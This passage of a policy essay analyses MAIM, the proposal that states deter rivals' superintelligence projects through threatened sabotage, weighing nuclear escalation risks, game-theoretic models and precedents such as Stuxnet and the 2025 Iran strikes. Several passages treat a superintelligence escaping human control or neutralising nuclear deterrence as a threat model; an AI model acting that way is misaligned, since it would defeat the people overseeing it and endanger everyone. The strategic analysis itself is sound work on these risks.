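The reply also deals with three of Wildeford and Delaney's seven conditions. A state that acts before any attack does not need weapons that can survive one, and does not have to work out who attacked it. The danger of losing control of AI, which makes AI a worse deterrent than nuclear weapons, gives rivals another motive for sabotage. The other four conditions still apply. A state that means to act early has to see the project in time, which AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) considers harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. It needs a line that its rival can recognise. The attack has to work, because failed sabotage neither stops the project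 nor punishes anyone. And the rival has to understand all this beforehand. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that understanding to come with time, since MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They add that intelligence agencies and cyber forces already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it.

The reply is weaker against the MIRI checklist, which does not mention retaliation or attribution and would apply equally well to a threat of economic sanctions.

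Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAD has helped to prevent nuclear war even though its supposed requirements, such as rational leaders and secure second-strike forces, have come under strain. They add that MAIM has an easier task, because it only has to hold for some years, until states can move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement. An arrangement with a 5 per cent chance of breaking down each year has about a 23 per cent chance of failing within five years and a 92 per cent chance within fifty.

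In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written after the reply appeared, Mazarr treats the difference from MAD as a fault. He argues that the Cold War never became a direct war because each side had a secure ability to retaliate, which made a first strike futile. MAIM, he writes, "inverts" this logic by relying on a constant threat to strike first. The nuclear equivalent would be a world in which both sides left their missiles in the open and reserved the right to destroy each other's. In Kroenig and Trager's model, vulnerable weapons are dangerous because their owner is tempted to fire them before losing them.

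An exposed datacentre is not quite as dangerous as an exposed missile, because its owner can't launch a half-trained model at an attacker. But the owner still has a reason to hurry. Mazarr thinks a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could then prevent the attack altogether. MAIM needs saboteurs to act before the project can protect itself, though it doesn't need a force that can survive a first strike.

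### Where nuclear weapons still come in

Nuclear weapons matter to MAIM in four ways. Superintelligence might negate nuclear deterrence, a conflict over sabotage might end in nuclear use, a saboteur's nuclear weapons protect it from reprisal, and a target's nuclear weapons let it threaten potential saboteurs. Only the first is an explicit part of the case made in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

That danger is the strategic monopoly described in *Superintelligence Strategy*, and Hendrycks and Khoja repeat the warning and use it to justify sabotage. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the description better fits the bid for dominance, and that sabotage can be a proportionate response to a rival who might escape the restraints of MAD. A state whose submarines could still destroy the rival's cities would have a weaker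 claim to self-defence. But it might still fear losing a conventional war, and its submarines couldn't protect it from an AI that nobody controlled. The possible loss of nuclear deterrence therefore strengthens the motive for sabotage, but it isn't the only motive.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed the scheme, does not mention the use of nuclear weapons as a step on its escalation ladder. The top rung, "broader hostilities", means climbing the escalation ladders that states already have or threatening things unrelated to AI. The paper leaves open how far such hostilities might go, so a conflict between nuclear powers could presumably end in nuclear war. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney lists what China might do to stop an American project. His list ends with tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, followed by nuclear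 explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across much of the United States. A few such explosions might set AI development back by years. He considers these nuclear attacks much less likely than cyberattacks.

Mazarr gives a more practical reason why a saboteur might turn to nuclear weapons. He says neither the United States nor China has any other way to hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. How much this matters depends on how many targets there are. Hendrycks thinks disabling one nearby power plant would be enough. That could be true while a recursion needs one of the very largest sites. But if the developer can move the work between dozens of sites, a saboteur has to settle for delaying it or consider using nuclear weapons.

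A nuclear arsenal would also protect the saboteur afterwards. If China wrecked an American datacentre, Washington would want to retaliate, but China's ability to destroy American cities would limit how far it went. This too is an inference, although Delaney comes close to stating it when he breaks the argument for MAIM into three premises:

- China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (he puts this at about 70 per cent).
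- If so, China sabotages American AI severely enough to delay it by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
- If it does, the United States backs down rather than risk a third world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more. The figures are one researcher's guesses, but they help to show how fear of nuclear war affects the scheme. Without that fear, China would probably be more willing to start (the second probability) and the United States less likely to back down (the third), so the overall effect of removing it is hard to predict.

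Nuclear weapons could also help the target to deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Khoja had conceded the general point in his comment about "effective hardening", but Hendrycks and Khoja do not discuss it in their essay, although one of their examples supports it. To show that a threat can deter without a precise red line, they note that American generals have indicated they would respond with nuclear force to a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. But cutting off a datacentre's electricity is one of the main ways Hendrycks proposes to stop it. If the generals' threat works as well as the example implies, it may discourage that kind of sabotage too.

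### When stopping costs as much as being stopped

The threat of sabotage deters a government only if the government would rather halt its AI programme than have it sabotaged. Rehman and colleagues doubt that governments have this preference. They argue, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state loses "essentially the same" by halting AI development as by suffering a maiming attack, because it ends up without its programme either way.

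Suppose success is worth V and sabotage stops the project with probability q. If the objection is right, a state that goes ahead gets V when the sabotage fails and is no worse off than before when it succeeds. Since holding back gains the state nothing, going ahead is the better choice whenever q is less than 1, and even a 99 per cent chance of sabotage would not deter it.

In the earlier calculation, a 90 per cent chance of sabotage was just enough to deter a state from pursuing a prize worth ten times the cost of the project. That assumed the state could save the cost by never starting. A state that has already built its datacentres for other reasons would save much less by not starting.

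To deter such a state, sabotage has to leave it worse off than stopping voluntarily would. If D is the extra loss, the state does better by holding back when

qD > (1 − q)V

This has the same form as George's formula, with sabotage in place of retaliation. D has to be more than a ninth of V if sabotage works nine times out of ten, and more than V if it works half the time. When the prize is control of the world, even a ninth of V is an enormous penalty.

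A state might sometimes lose less by having its project sabotaged than by giving it up. If sabotage only delays the project, the state loses some months but can try again, an opportunity it would lose by giving up. A state that stops while its rival carries on may also fall behind permanently. MAIM therefore has to restrain both sides, or at least convince each side that it can still stop the other.

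The MIRI essay also concludes that the threat of delay is too weak to deter a state that hopes to dominate the world. To deter such a state, MAIM would probably have to threaten punishment beyond the AI project, such as attacks on non-AI assets or general hostilities. That would mean giving up deterrence by denial, which strategists often consider more stable and less likely to escalate.

The need for inspections could push states in the same direction. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage could force rivals to accept them. But as the MIRI essay points out, a state that needs inspections to identify a dangerous project cannot credibly threaten to sabotage that project if its rival refuses them. It would have to threaten something other than the project.

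Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Rivals could respond with increasingly severe interventions, each signaling that they were prepared to go further. The racing state would have to spend heavily on protection whether or not an attack came, leaving less for research. If rivals reserved their threats for the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, the state might choose safer ones. If it instead fortified its project and refused to negotiate, rivals would know that it was belligerent and could consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that, in practice, a state expecting all this would still race.

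Most of this would slow a racing state down or reveal its intentions, which is useful but not enough to deter it. Reserving threats for an intelligence recursion answers the objection better. A state could give up fully automated AI research and keep the rest of its AI industry, including the customers and the revenue. If it started a recursion anyway, it would risk its datacentres and all the other work they do, so it would lose more by being stopped than by giving up the recursion itself.

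The size of D would depend on the method. Corrupting a single training run wastes some of the developer's computing time, so D is small. Destroying a datacentre makes D much larger but also risks war. The objection of Rehman and colleagues therefore applies best to the discreet methods that the proposal favours.

If sabotage alone does too little damage to deter a state, the "sober next steps" have to provide the rest of the deterrent. Hendrycks and Khoja don't specify these steps, and some options are not nuclear. They note elsewhere that the supply chains for the best AI hardware are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years. Economic sanctions would also hurt. But a government that believes it is close to world dominance might put up with both. Rivals could then threaten war, though if both sides have nuclear weapons, a war would endanger the rivals too. The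 threat is credible mainly in Schelling's sense, as a risk of catastrophe that neither side fully controls, so at that point MAIM does rely on the fear of nuclear war.

### A saboteur without nuclear weapons

Suppose Japan became alarmed about an American intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja think even allies would have good reason to worry, since a loss of control would threaten them too. Japan has no nuclear arsenal for superintelligence to neutralize, but its other reasons to act would remain. It could also take the lower steps on the escalation ladder, such as spying and hacking, because these don't require nuclear weapons.

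If Washington discovered Japan's sabotage, it could impose severe economic or military penalties without putting any American city at risk from Japan. Japan relies on the United States for nuclear protection and could hardly expect that protection against the United States itself. Its safety would therefore depend on staying hidden. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that sabotage can deter even when nobody can attribute it, but a saboteur that has to stay hidden could not issue a warning in advance or climb the escalation ladder openly to show its resolve, both of which MAIM recommends. It could at most add to the general risk of sabotage that American developers face.

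Russia has the opposite combination, a weak AI industry and a large nuclear arsenal. Delaney suggests that it may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has no other way to compete. Hendrycks and Khoja think that states in Russia's position might even prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models. MAIM would hardly be mutual in this case, since wrecking Russian datacentres in return would achieve little. The United States would have to retaliate in some other way, and would have to be careful because Russia has nuclear weapons. A nuclear arsenal therefore seems more useful to a state that openly sabotages its rivals than an AI project of its own.

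### A target without nuclear weapons

The threat of sabotage is most credible when the target, like Iran, has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Stuxnet damaged Iran's centrifuges and American aircraft bombed its enrichment sites in June 2025, and neither attack depended on mutual assured destruction. Three months after the bombing, Hendrycks and Khoja offered the campaign against Iran's nuclear programme as their model for MAIM.

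Wildeford and Delaney note in a footnote that a state the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as a nuclear power crosses the red line by launching a weapon, while any other state crosses it by building one. MAIM draws the line at building superintelligence, so it looks more like enforcing non-proliferation than like MAD. The MIRI essay compares MAIM with a similar 2023 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

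Iran is better evidence that states will carry out preventive attacks than that the threat of attack deters. Its government kept enriching uranium through years of sabotage, sanctions and threats. Fear of attack may have helped keep it from building a bomb, but its programme still went far enough for the United States to attack in June 2025. A state approaching superintelligence in small steps could likewise misjudge how far it can go before being attacked. An American president considering bombing a Chinese datacentre would also face a risk that Iran did not pose, because China can destroy American cities in retaliation.

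## Whether a state would sabotage a nuclear-armed rival

The United States, China and Russia can each expect to retaliate after a nuclear attack today. A government considering sabotaging a rival's AI project therefore has to consider what the rival might do in return, which could make its threat hard to believe.

### The target's counter-threat

Wildeford and Delaney see the biggest problem with MAIM's credibility as the ability of an AI project's owner to threaten to answer sabotage with something much worse. If the would-be saboteur believes the threat, it will leave the project alone. In their example, a Chinese cyberattack on an American project would carry some risk of nuclear war, and a missile strike would carry a larger one. China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination.

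The owner could strengthen its threat by committing in advance to massive retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney consider such a strategy risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

They also argue that a threat of sabotage might fail even without the risk of nuclear retaliation. Governments regard training an AI as normal business and firing missiles at a datacentre as outrageous, so the saboteur would look like the aggressor. The US government might mistake a sincere Chinese warning for a bluff. Even if it believed the warning, it might not comply, because a president who slowed American AI down in response could be accused of giving in to blackmail.

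The owner's threat to retaliate is also hard to believe. If the United States started a nuclear war over a datacentre, it would probably lose its own cities, so threatening to do so resembles Schelling's example of a small European power ordering the Soviet Union out of Hungary. The threat can still deter a saboteur who is not certain of retaliation but fears that a crisis might get out of hand. The saboteur's estimate of that risk depends partly on what the owner has said about using nuclear weapons.

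### American and Chinese nuclear doctrine

Wildeford and Delaney base their example on the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration's statement of nuclear policy. It said the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples were attacks on American or allied civilians and infrastructure, and on nuclear forces or the systems that command them and warn of an attack. The passage does not name cyberattacks, so Wildeford and Delaney are inferring that it covers them. The inference is reasonable, because a cyberattack can damage infrastructure.

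The inference is strongest for a cyberattack that blacks out a whole region and kills people, and very weak for one that spoils a training run. Disabling a single power plant to stop a datacentre, the method Hendrycks has suggested, falls in between, and the strength of the inference would depend largely on who else used the electricity.

The Biden administration kept the phrase "extreme circumstances" in its 2022 review. It considered promising never to use nuclear weapons first but decided against it, partly because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic damage. Neither review discusses attacks on AI datacentres.

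China has promised since its first nuclear test, in 1964, that it will never use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances, and it repeated the promise in an arms control white paper in November 2025. If Beijing means this literally, the United States could sabotage a Chinese AI project with cyberattacks or conventional weapons without facing nuclear retaliation. But the Pentagon has judged in its annual reports on the Chinese military that Beijing would probably consider a nuclear response to a conventional attack that endangered its nuclear forces or did damage comparable to a nuclear strike. Few attacks on an AI project would do either, unless the project shared computers with China's nuclear command.

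These policies make MAIM harder for China than for the United States. China has more reason to threaten sabotage for now, but the United States has kept the option of using nuclear weapons first, while China has publicly given it up. Either government can abandon its declared policy in a crisis, and each presumably discounts what the other says.

### Vague threats on both sides

Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same American ambiguity to defend MAIM against the complaint that it lacks clear red lines, noting that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. They also point to the law, where deliberately loose terms such as "reasonable" still govern people's behaviour. They consider tax law, which avoids such terms, unusually fragile.

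They accept that a threshold can be too vague, and say that threatening sabotage at "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most cognitive work) would achieve little. They suggest starting with a loose red line and making it clearer through regular talks. If the talks fail, the rival would learn from an early, limited act of sabotage that it had gone too far.

Hendrycks and Khoja may be right that vague threats deter, but the vague threat that protects the power grid would also discourage some sabotage. The same crisis would then involve two vague threats, one against the AI project and one against sabotaging it.

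The project's owner would have the easier position, because it can wait to see whether anyone attacks, while the saboteur has to act first to stop work already under way. This makes the threat of sabotage similar to what Schelling called compellence. A threat made before any intelligence recursion began would be closer to ordinary deterrence, which is a good argument for agreeing on that red line early.

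The American power grid is also weaker evidence than it looks, because fear of nuclear retaliation may have protected it, or major powers may have had too little to gain from attacking it in peacetime. In February 2024, American security agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had gained lasting access to the networks of US energy, water, transport and communications companies, apparently so that they could cause disruption in a future crisis. So the vague threat of nuclear retaliation did not stop China from preparing an attack, even if it helped discourage China from carrying one out. A state could likewise spend years ready to sabotage AI projects without deciding to do it.

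### How sabotage could lead to nuclear war

Rehman and colleagues worry that a state with poor intelligence about a rival's AI project might attack it too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this could happen, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that a frightened government would consider attacking even if no one had proposed MAIM, and that the proposal at least includes measures to prevent misunderstandings, such as escalation ladders and inspections.

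That reply is fair about the original motive, but Hendrycks and Khoja also want sabotage against a bid for superintelligence to become more acceptable under international norms. If governments came to see such attacks as legitimate, they would probably carry out more of them, including some based on bad intelligence. MAIM would then reduce the danger only if its safeguards prevented more attacks than the new norm encouraged.

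The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is not in any country's interest, even the likely winner's, and they examine deterrence as an alternative. They worry about how a crisis might go wrong as AI projects become more secure. Governments will guard the leading projects more closely as the stakes rise, and the projects may use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix flaws in their own software, so cyberattacks might stop working. They point out that even in wartime, states with strong cyber forces have rarely managed to do severe damage to a chosen target. Once covert methods fail, a state can threaten a rival's project only with missiles.

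At that point a mistake could be disastrous. Suppose one state starts hiding its most advanced work, and its rival wrongly concludes that a particular datacentre is training the most powerful AI yet. The rival fires missiles at it to uphold deterrence, and the two countries are now in a conflict that could become nuclear.

A government might also fail to recognise the threat of attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. They borrow a saying from the history of nuclear crises, that there is always "someone who doesn't get the word". A leader who thinks superintelligence is hype will not expect anyone to go to war over a datacentre, and so will not be deterred.

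They also don't expect the standoff to last. Algorithms and chips would keep improving while the big projects were on hold, until a developer could pass the old frontier without a huge datacentre. They think escalation would be quite plausible if the rivals had not become less hostile by then.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still don't reject deterrence, because an AI race would also make nuclear war more likely. A losing state might start a preventive war, and governments would have less time to negotiate or calm a crisis. They say they can't tell whether racing or deterrence carries the greater nuclear risk. They think deterrence deserves most consideration when there is substantial evidence that an AI catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage is close.

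### Whether restraint can be an equilibrium

Another objection to MAIM, known as the "jackpot jinx", is that it has no stable outcome. In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium under MAD because neither side can gain by launching an attack. According to the objection, MAIM has no similar equilibrium because superintelligence offers a potentially infinite prize and sabotage only delays it, so states would always do better by pursuing superintelligence.

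Taken literally, the objection is wrong. The mathematician John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with a finite number of players and options has at least one equilibrium, provided that the payoffs are finite and players may choose at random. The theorem does not cover an infinite prize, but such a prize would lead to absurd decisions. A 1 per cent chance of winning it would be worth as much as a 99 per cent chance, so a government would not care whether its project was likely to succeed. No finite penalty could deter the government from anything that might help it win, including nuclear war.

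A more reasonable version of the objection is that there is no equilibrium in which both states hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs are useful for testing this. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. They then lower the payoff for both racing from 2 to 1, because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser. A state's payoffs are then:

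| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 1 |

Only the order of these numbers means much. If the rival holds back, the state does equally well whether it races or not, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. The equilibrium is fragile because racing also protects the state if the rival turns out to be racing.

In a simple model, MAIM's threat of sabotage could make restraint more attractive. Suppose a state that races alone expects its rival to sabotage it half the time, and gets a payoff of 1 when that happens. Racing alone is then worth 2 on average, so the state is better off holding back as long as its rival does. (If sabotage left it no worse off than stopping voluntarily, as Rehman and colleagues suggest, racing alone would still be worth 3 and the threat would change nothing.) But mutual racing remains an equilibrium, so two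 suspicious governments could still end up racing.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Root (2026), models the United States and China as players in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for both countries to sabotage each other. This result contradicts the claim that there is no equilibrium, but it does not support MAIM, which is meant to make sabotage unnecessary.

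Root then adds destabilising "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the competition worse. This is surprising for repeated play, because players who expect to meet again usually find it easier to cooperate. Cooperation could become possible once he includes the accumulating risks of misuse, proliferation and AI that escapes control.

A separate model from RAND also represents the decision to speed up as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of moving first and the perceived risks. The results of all these models depend on payoffs that nobody can measure, so the models can show which outcomes are consistent with a set of beliefs but are little help in predicting which one will occur.

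A Nash equilibrium can also rest on a bluff. If China believes that the United States would sabotage a Chinese AI project, China holds back, and nobody learns whether the threat was real. In 1965, the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test, under which a threat is credible only if carrying it out would be the best choice once the other side had ignored it. MAIM passes this test only if a state would still want to attack after its rival had started racing.

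### When sabotage is worth the risk

A simple inequality shows what that decision depends on. Sabotage is worth carrying out if

s × p × b × W > e × N + c

where

- s is the chance that the sabotage works,
- p is the chance that the project would otherwise reach superintelligence,
- b is the chance that this superintelligence would defeat nuclear retaliation,
- W is the loss from being dominated,
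- e is the chance that sabotage leads to nuclear war,
- N is the loss from nuclear war, and
- c covers all other costs, such as sanctions.

Suppose nuclear war would be a loss of 100 and domination a loss of 60. If s and p are both 0.5 and b is 0.6, the expected gain from sabotage is 9. With a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war and other losses of 2, the expected loss from sabotage is 7, so the state should go ahead. If the chance of nuclear war is 10 per cent, the expected loss rises to 12, so the state should hold back and its threat is not credible. The expected gain and loss are equal when the chance is 7 per cent. Nobody can estimate the chance of nuclear war accurately enough to tell 5 per cent from 10, so two competent advisers could easily give opposite recommendations.

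The method of sabotage changes several of these numbers at once. The next table compares three methods, with p, b, W and N unchanged and invented values for the other numbers.

| Method | Chance it works (s) | Chance of nuclear war (e) | Other costs (c) | Expected gain | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 1 |
| Overt cyberattack | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
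| Missile strike | 0.8 | 0.2 | 5 | 14.4 | 25 |

With these values, covert sabotage is easily worth the risk and a missile strike is not. But a 20 per cent chance of sabotage is far below the 90 per cent needed to deter a state whose prize is worth ten times the cost of its project. A nuclear-armed rival would therefore believe a threat of covert sabotage but not be deterred by it, and would find threats to use stronger methods hard to believe.

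A saboteur could improve its chances by trying repeatedly. Five independent attempts with a 20 per cent chance each would succeed 67 per cent of the time, and eleven would succeed 91 per cent. Real attempts would not be independent, because a developer that discovered one would look for others and repair the weakness. Each attempt would also add to the risk of war. Still, a long campaign of discreet sabotage seems a more believable threat than a single dramatic attack.

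Letting the race continue could also lead to nuclear war, so e should include only the risk that sabotage adds. If sabotage carries a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war and letting the race continue carries 4 per cent, the added risk is 6 per cent. The expected loss in the first example is then 8, less than the gain of 9, and the threat is credible again. The threat's credibility can therefore depend on how the two risks compare, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open.

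The value of b is just as uncertain. Delaney expects even a superintelligence to struggle against nuclear deterrence, because a state can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and physically disabling a whole arsenal would be very difficult. In the example with a 5 per cent risk of war, sabotage is not worthwhile if b is below about 0.47. A state that trusted its submarines to preserve its deterrent would therefore have less reason to sabotage a rival.

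The inequality leaves out the danger that nobody would control the superintelligence. If the saboteur thought there was a 10 per cent chance that a completed system would escape and do as much harm as a nuclear war, preventing that would add 2.5 to the expected gain. If sabotage carried a 10 per cent risk of war, the expected gain would then be 11.5 and the expected loss still 12, so sabotage would fall just short of being worthwhile.

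### Attacks on states without nuclear weapons

Past attempts to stop nuclear programmes are the closest precedents for preventive sabotage. In these cases, states sometimes decided not to attack, even when the target could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

The United States made such a decision about China. In July 1963, President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would take action against the Chinese programme or tolerate American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964, President Johnson and his senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack, and China tested one the next month. A State Department study had concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the military balance enough to justify the risks of attacking. In terms of the inequality, the Americans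 thought W was low, but a government that took superintelligence seriously would put it much higher.

Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with either. When Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran fired missiles at Israel and at a US air base in Qatar. The attackers could accept such retaliation because it could not destroy their cities, so the Iranian precedent shows what states will do when e is close to zero.

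### Sabotage between nuclear powers

The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969, when China already had a small number of nuclear weapons. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border that March. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear installations. No strike followed, and Moscow may have been bluffing. China agreed to talks that autumn, which suggests that a threat of preventive attack can put pressure on a weakly armed nuclear state, but it kept its nuclear programme.

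Nuclear powers have been more willing to sabotage each other in secret. In the early 1980s, the CIA learned from a French-run spy which Western technology the Soviet Union was trying to steal, and arranged for the Soviets to get faulty versions. An official who helped plan the operation later wrote that defective chips ended up in Soviet military equipment and flawed turbines on a gas pipeline. A more famous claim, that sabotaged software caused a huge pipeline explosion in 1982, is disputed. The operation resembles the covert sabotage step of MAIM's escalation ladder quite closely, since it corrupted a rival's technology without an obvious attack to retaliate against.

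North Korea is a more recent case. American officials told reporters in 2015 that the United States had tried to use a version of Stuxnet against North Korea's nuclear programme about five years earlier, but could not reach the isolated computers that ran it. North Korea had already tested two nuclear devices by the time of the attempt. Later reports described American cyber operations against its missile tests. Many of those tests failed, though experts disagree about whether sabotage was the reason.

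| Target | Nuclear weapons at the time? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | No | The United States considered an attack and decided against it |
| China, 1969 | Yes, a few | The Soviet Union hinted at an attack but did not carry it out |
| Soviet Union, early 1980s | Yes | The CIA supplied faulty technology |
| Iran, Stuxnet | No | Covert sabotage destroyed centrifuges |
| North Korea, from about 2010 | Yes | The United States reportedly tried covert cyber sabotage, with uncertain results |
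| Iran, June 2025 | No | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites |

The attackers in these cases bombed only a country without nuclear weapons and used only covert methods against nuclear powers. This agrees with the inequality, but six cases are too few to establish a rule, and the most successful covert sabotage may never have become public.

Ukraine is an exception. In June 2025 it used drones smuggled into Russia on lorries to damage strategic bombers at several air bases. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and the bombers were part of Russia's nuclear force, yet Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. The two countries were already at war, so Ukraine was not risking peace by attacking. The episode suggests that e can stay fairly low even for an open attack on something a nuclear power values highly, but an American or Chinese leader would still be gambling that the other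 side would show the same restraint.

### Attacks on datacentres

States have already attacked datacentres, though not to stop a bid for superintelligence. In March 2026, after the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged Amazon datacentres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain and interrupted cloud services in the region. The attack showed that cheap drones can put a commercial datacentre out of action. But it is weak evidence of whether China would attack a datacentre in Virginia in peacetime, because the war had already started and the datacentres, though owned by an American company, were in countries without nuclear weapons.

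An attack on American soil might be hard to recognise. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on seven two-hour games, held between June 2025 and April 2026, in which players including former federal officials acted as American policymakers. In the scenario, China runs an information campaign that exploits public anger about AI, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to distinguish between protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack, and to identify those responsible in time to respond.

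If real officials had the same difficulty, a saboteur could use domestic unrest as cover, and the victim would be less likely to retaliate quickly. That would lower e and make sabotage more tempting. But slow attribution could also lead the victim to blame the wrong country. The game's designers wrote the Chinese attacks into the scenario, so the results are not evidence that China would carry them out.

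### The Breakwater game

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game that addresses the decision to attack more directly. In the game, the United States and China are in an AI race, and either might attack parts of the other's AI industry, by cyberattack, military force or other means, to gain a lead or to stop the other from reaching AGI first. The game is meant to explore when competitors would resort to such attacks, how their beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. In the inequality, beliefs about AI progress affect p most directly, so a player who expects AGI soon should be more willing to attack than one who thinks it is decades away.

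RAND published the overview in April 2026, when it had only begun playing the game, and presents the results as initial observations and hypotheses. The results can suggest which considerations matter to players, but a handful of early games cannot reliably show how likely a government would be to order sabotage or how likely sabotage would be to lead to war.

Other research on the question is speculative too. In an August 2026 report, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI exists or is imminent and asks how it would affect US-China rivalry. CNAS (2026) describes its method as "informed speculation" and notes that the subject has had comparatively little rigorous study. Players in a war game also lose nothing if they misjudge the risk of nuclear war, so they may be bolder than officials whose own cities are at stake.

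## If nuclear retaliation survives superintelligence

In the previous section's example, sabotage was worth the risk because the saboteur saw a 60 per cent chance that a rival's superintelligence would defeat its nuclear retaliation. Many specialists in nuclear strategy would put that chance much lower. If they are right, a state that loses the race to superintelligence could still destroy the winner's cities, so it would have less reason to risk a war over the winner's datacentres. Goldstein and Salib argue in a March 2025 commentary published by LawAI, a legal research institute, that whoever wins the race will not "rule the world" if nuclear deterrence holds.

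### What the winner still could not do

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025 that once two states can retaliate against each other, disputes depend less on which is stronger than on which is willing to run the higher risk of nuclear war. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States has little leverage over Russia on issues that Russia cares about enough. The combined economy of the United States and South Korea is a thousand times the size of North Korea's, and they still struggle to make North Korea do anything important.

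The political scientist James Fearon makes a similar argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A state with AI-designed drones might win every battle, but a rival fighting for its survival could still be willing to accept more risk. Fearon concludes that reaching advanced AI first, including superintelligence, is unlikely to bring a military advantage big enough to justify an all-out race or a preventive attack.

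Fearon also objects to dismissing any defence a state might adopt because somebody can imagine a machine clever enough to defeat it. If we accept that reasoning, he says, the only rational policy is to destroy all AI research everywhere at once. He prefers to ask what even a superintelligence could not do. It could not break the laws of physics, or predict which way a general will attack if he decides by tossing a coin in private. It would also struggle to forecast a complicated, one-time event that nobody can rehearse, such as a disarming strike.

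### Whether China would expect to lose everything

Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the survival of nuclear deterrence as his main reason for doubting the first of his three premises, that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. An attacker that could not hack into isolated command systems might try other methods, such as using tiny drones to jam missile launchers with small explosions, but it would probably miss some launchers. Dozens of warheads could remain, and the victim would probably fire them.

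He still gives the premise about 70 per cent because it concerns what China will expect, and he thinks China will pay much more attention to AI as its effects become obvious. If China's confidence in its nuclear forces lowered that figure to 30 per cent, and his figures for the other two premises stayed the same, the chance that MAIM delays AI by six months or more would fall from about 25 per cent to 11 per cent.

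Part of the premise could be true even if every Chinese missile survived. Delaney counts China as disempowered if the Communist Party loses power or if China stops being a great power. Nuclear weapons protect much better against the first outcome than the second. North Korea, Fearon's preferred example, is safe from invasion, but no Chinese leader would be content with its place in the world.

### What a disarming strike would have to achieve

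An attacker could defeat a rival's retaliation by destroying its weapons, cutting its leaders off from their forces, or shooting down whatever it launches. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI could help with all three, but doubt that it could make an attacker confident enough to try.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly have to listen, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. The defender could respond with jamming and decoys, including loudspeakers that play recordings of a submarine. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attacker would have to find every submarine.

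Russia and China also carry missiles on lorries, which they can hide under bridges and in tunnels. AI is already good at the kind of search needed to find them, and the United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. But dummy lorries and nets over roads are cheap countermeasures. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) also points out that finding a launcher is easier than destroying it before it fires or moves.

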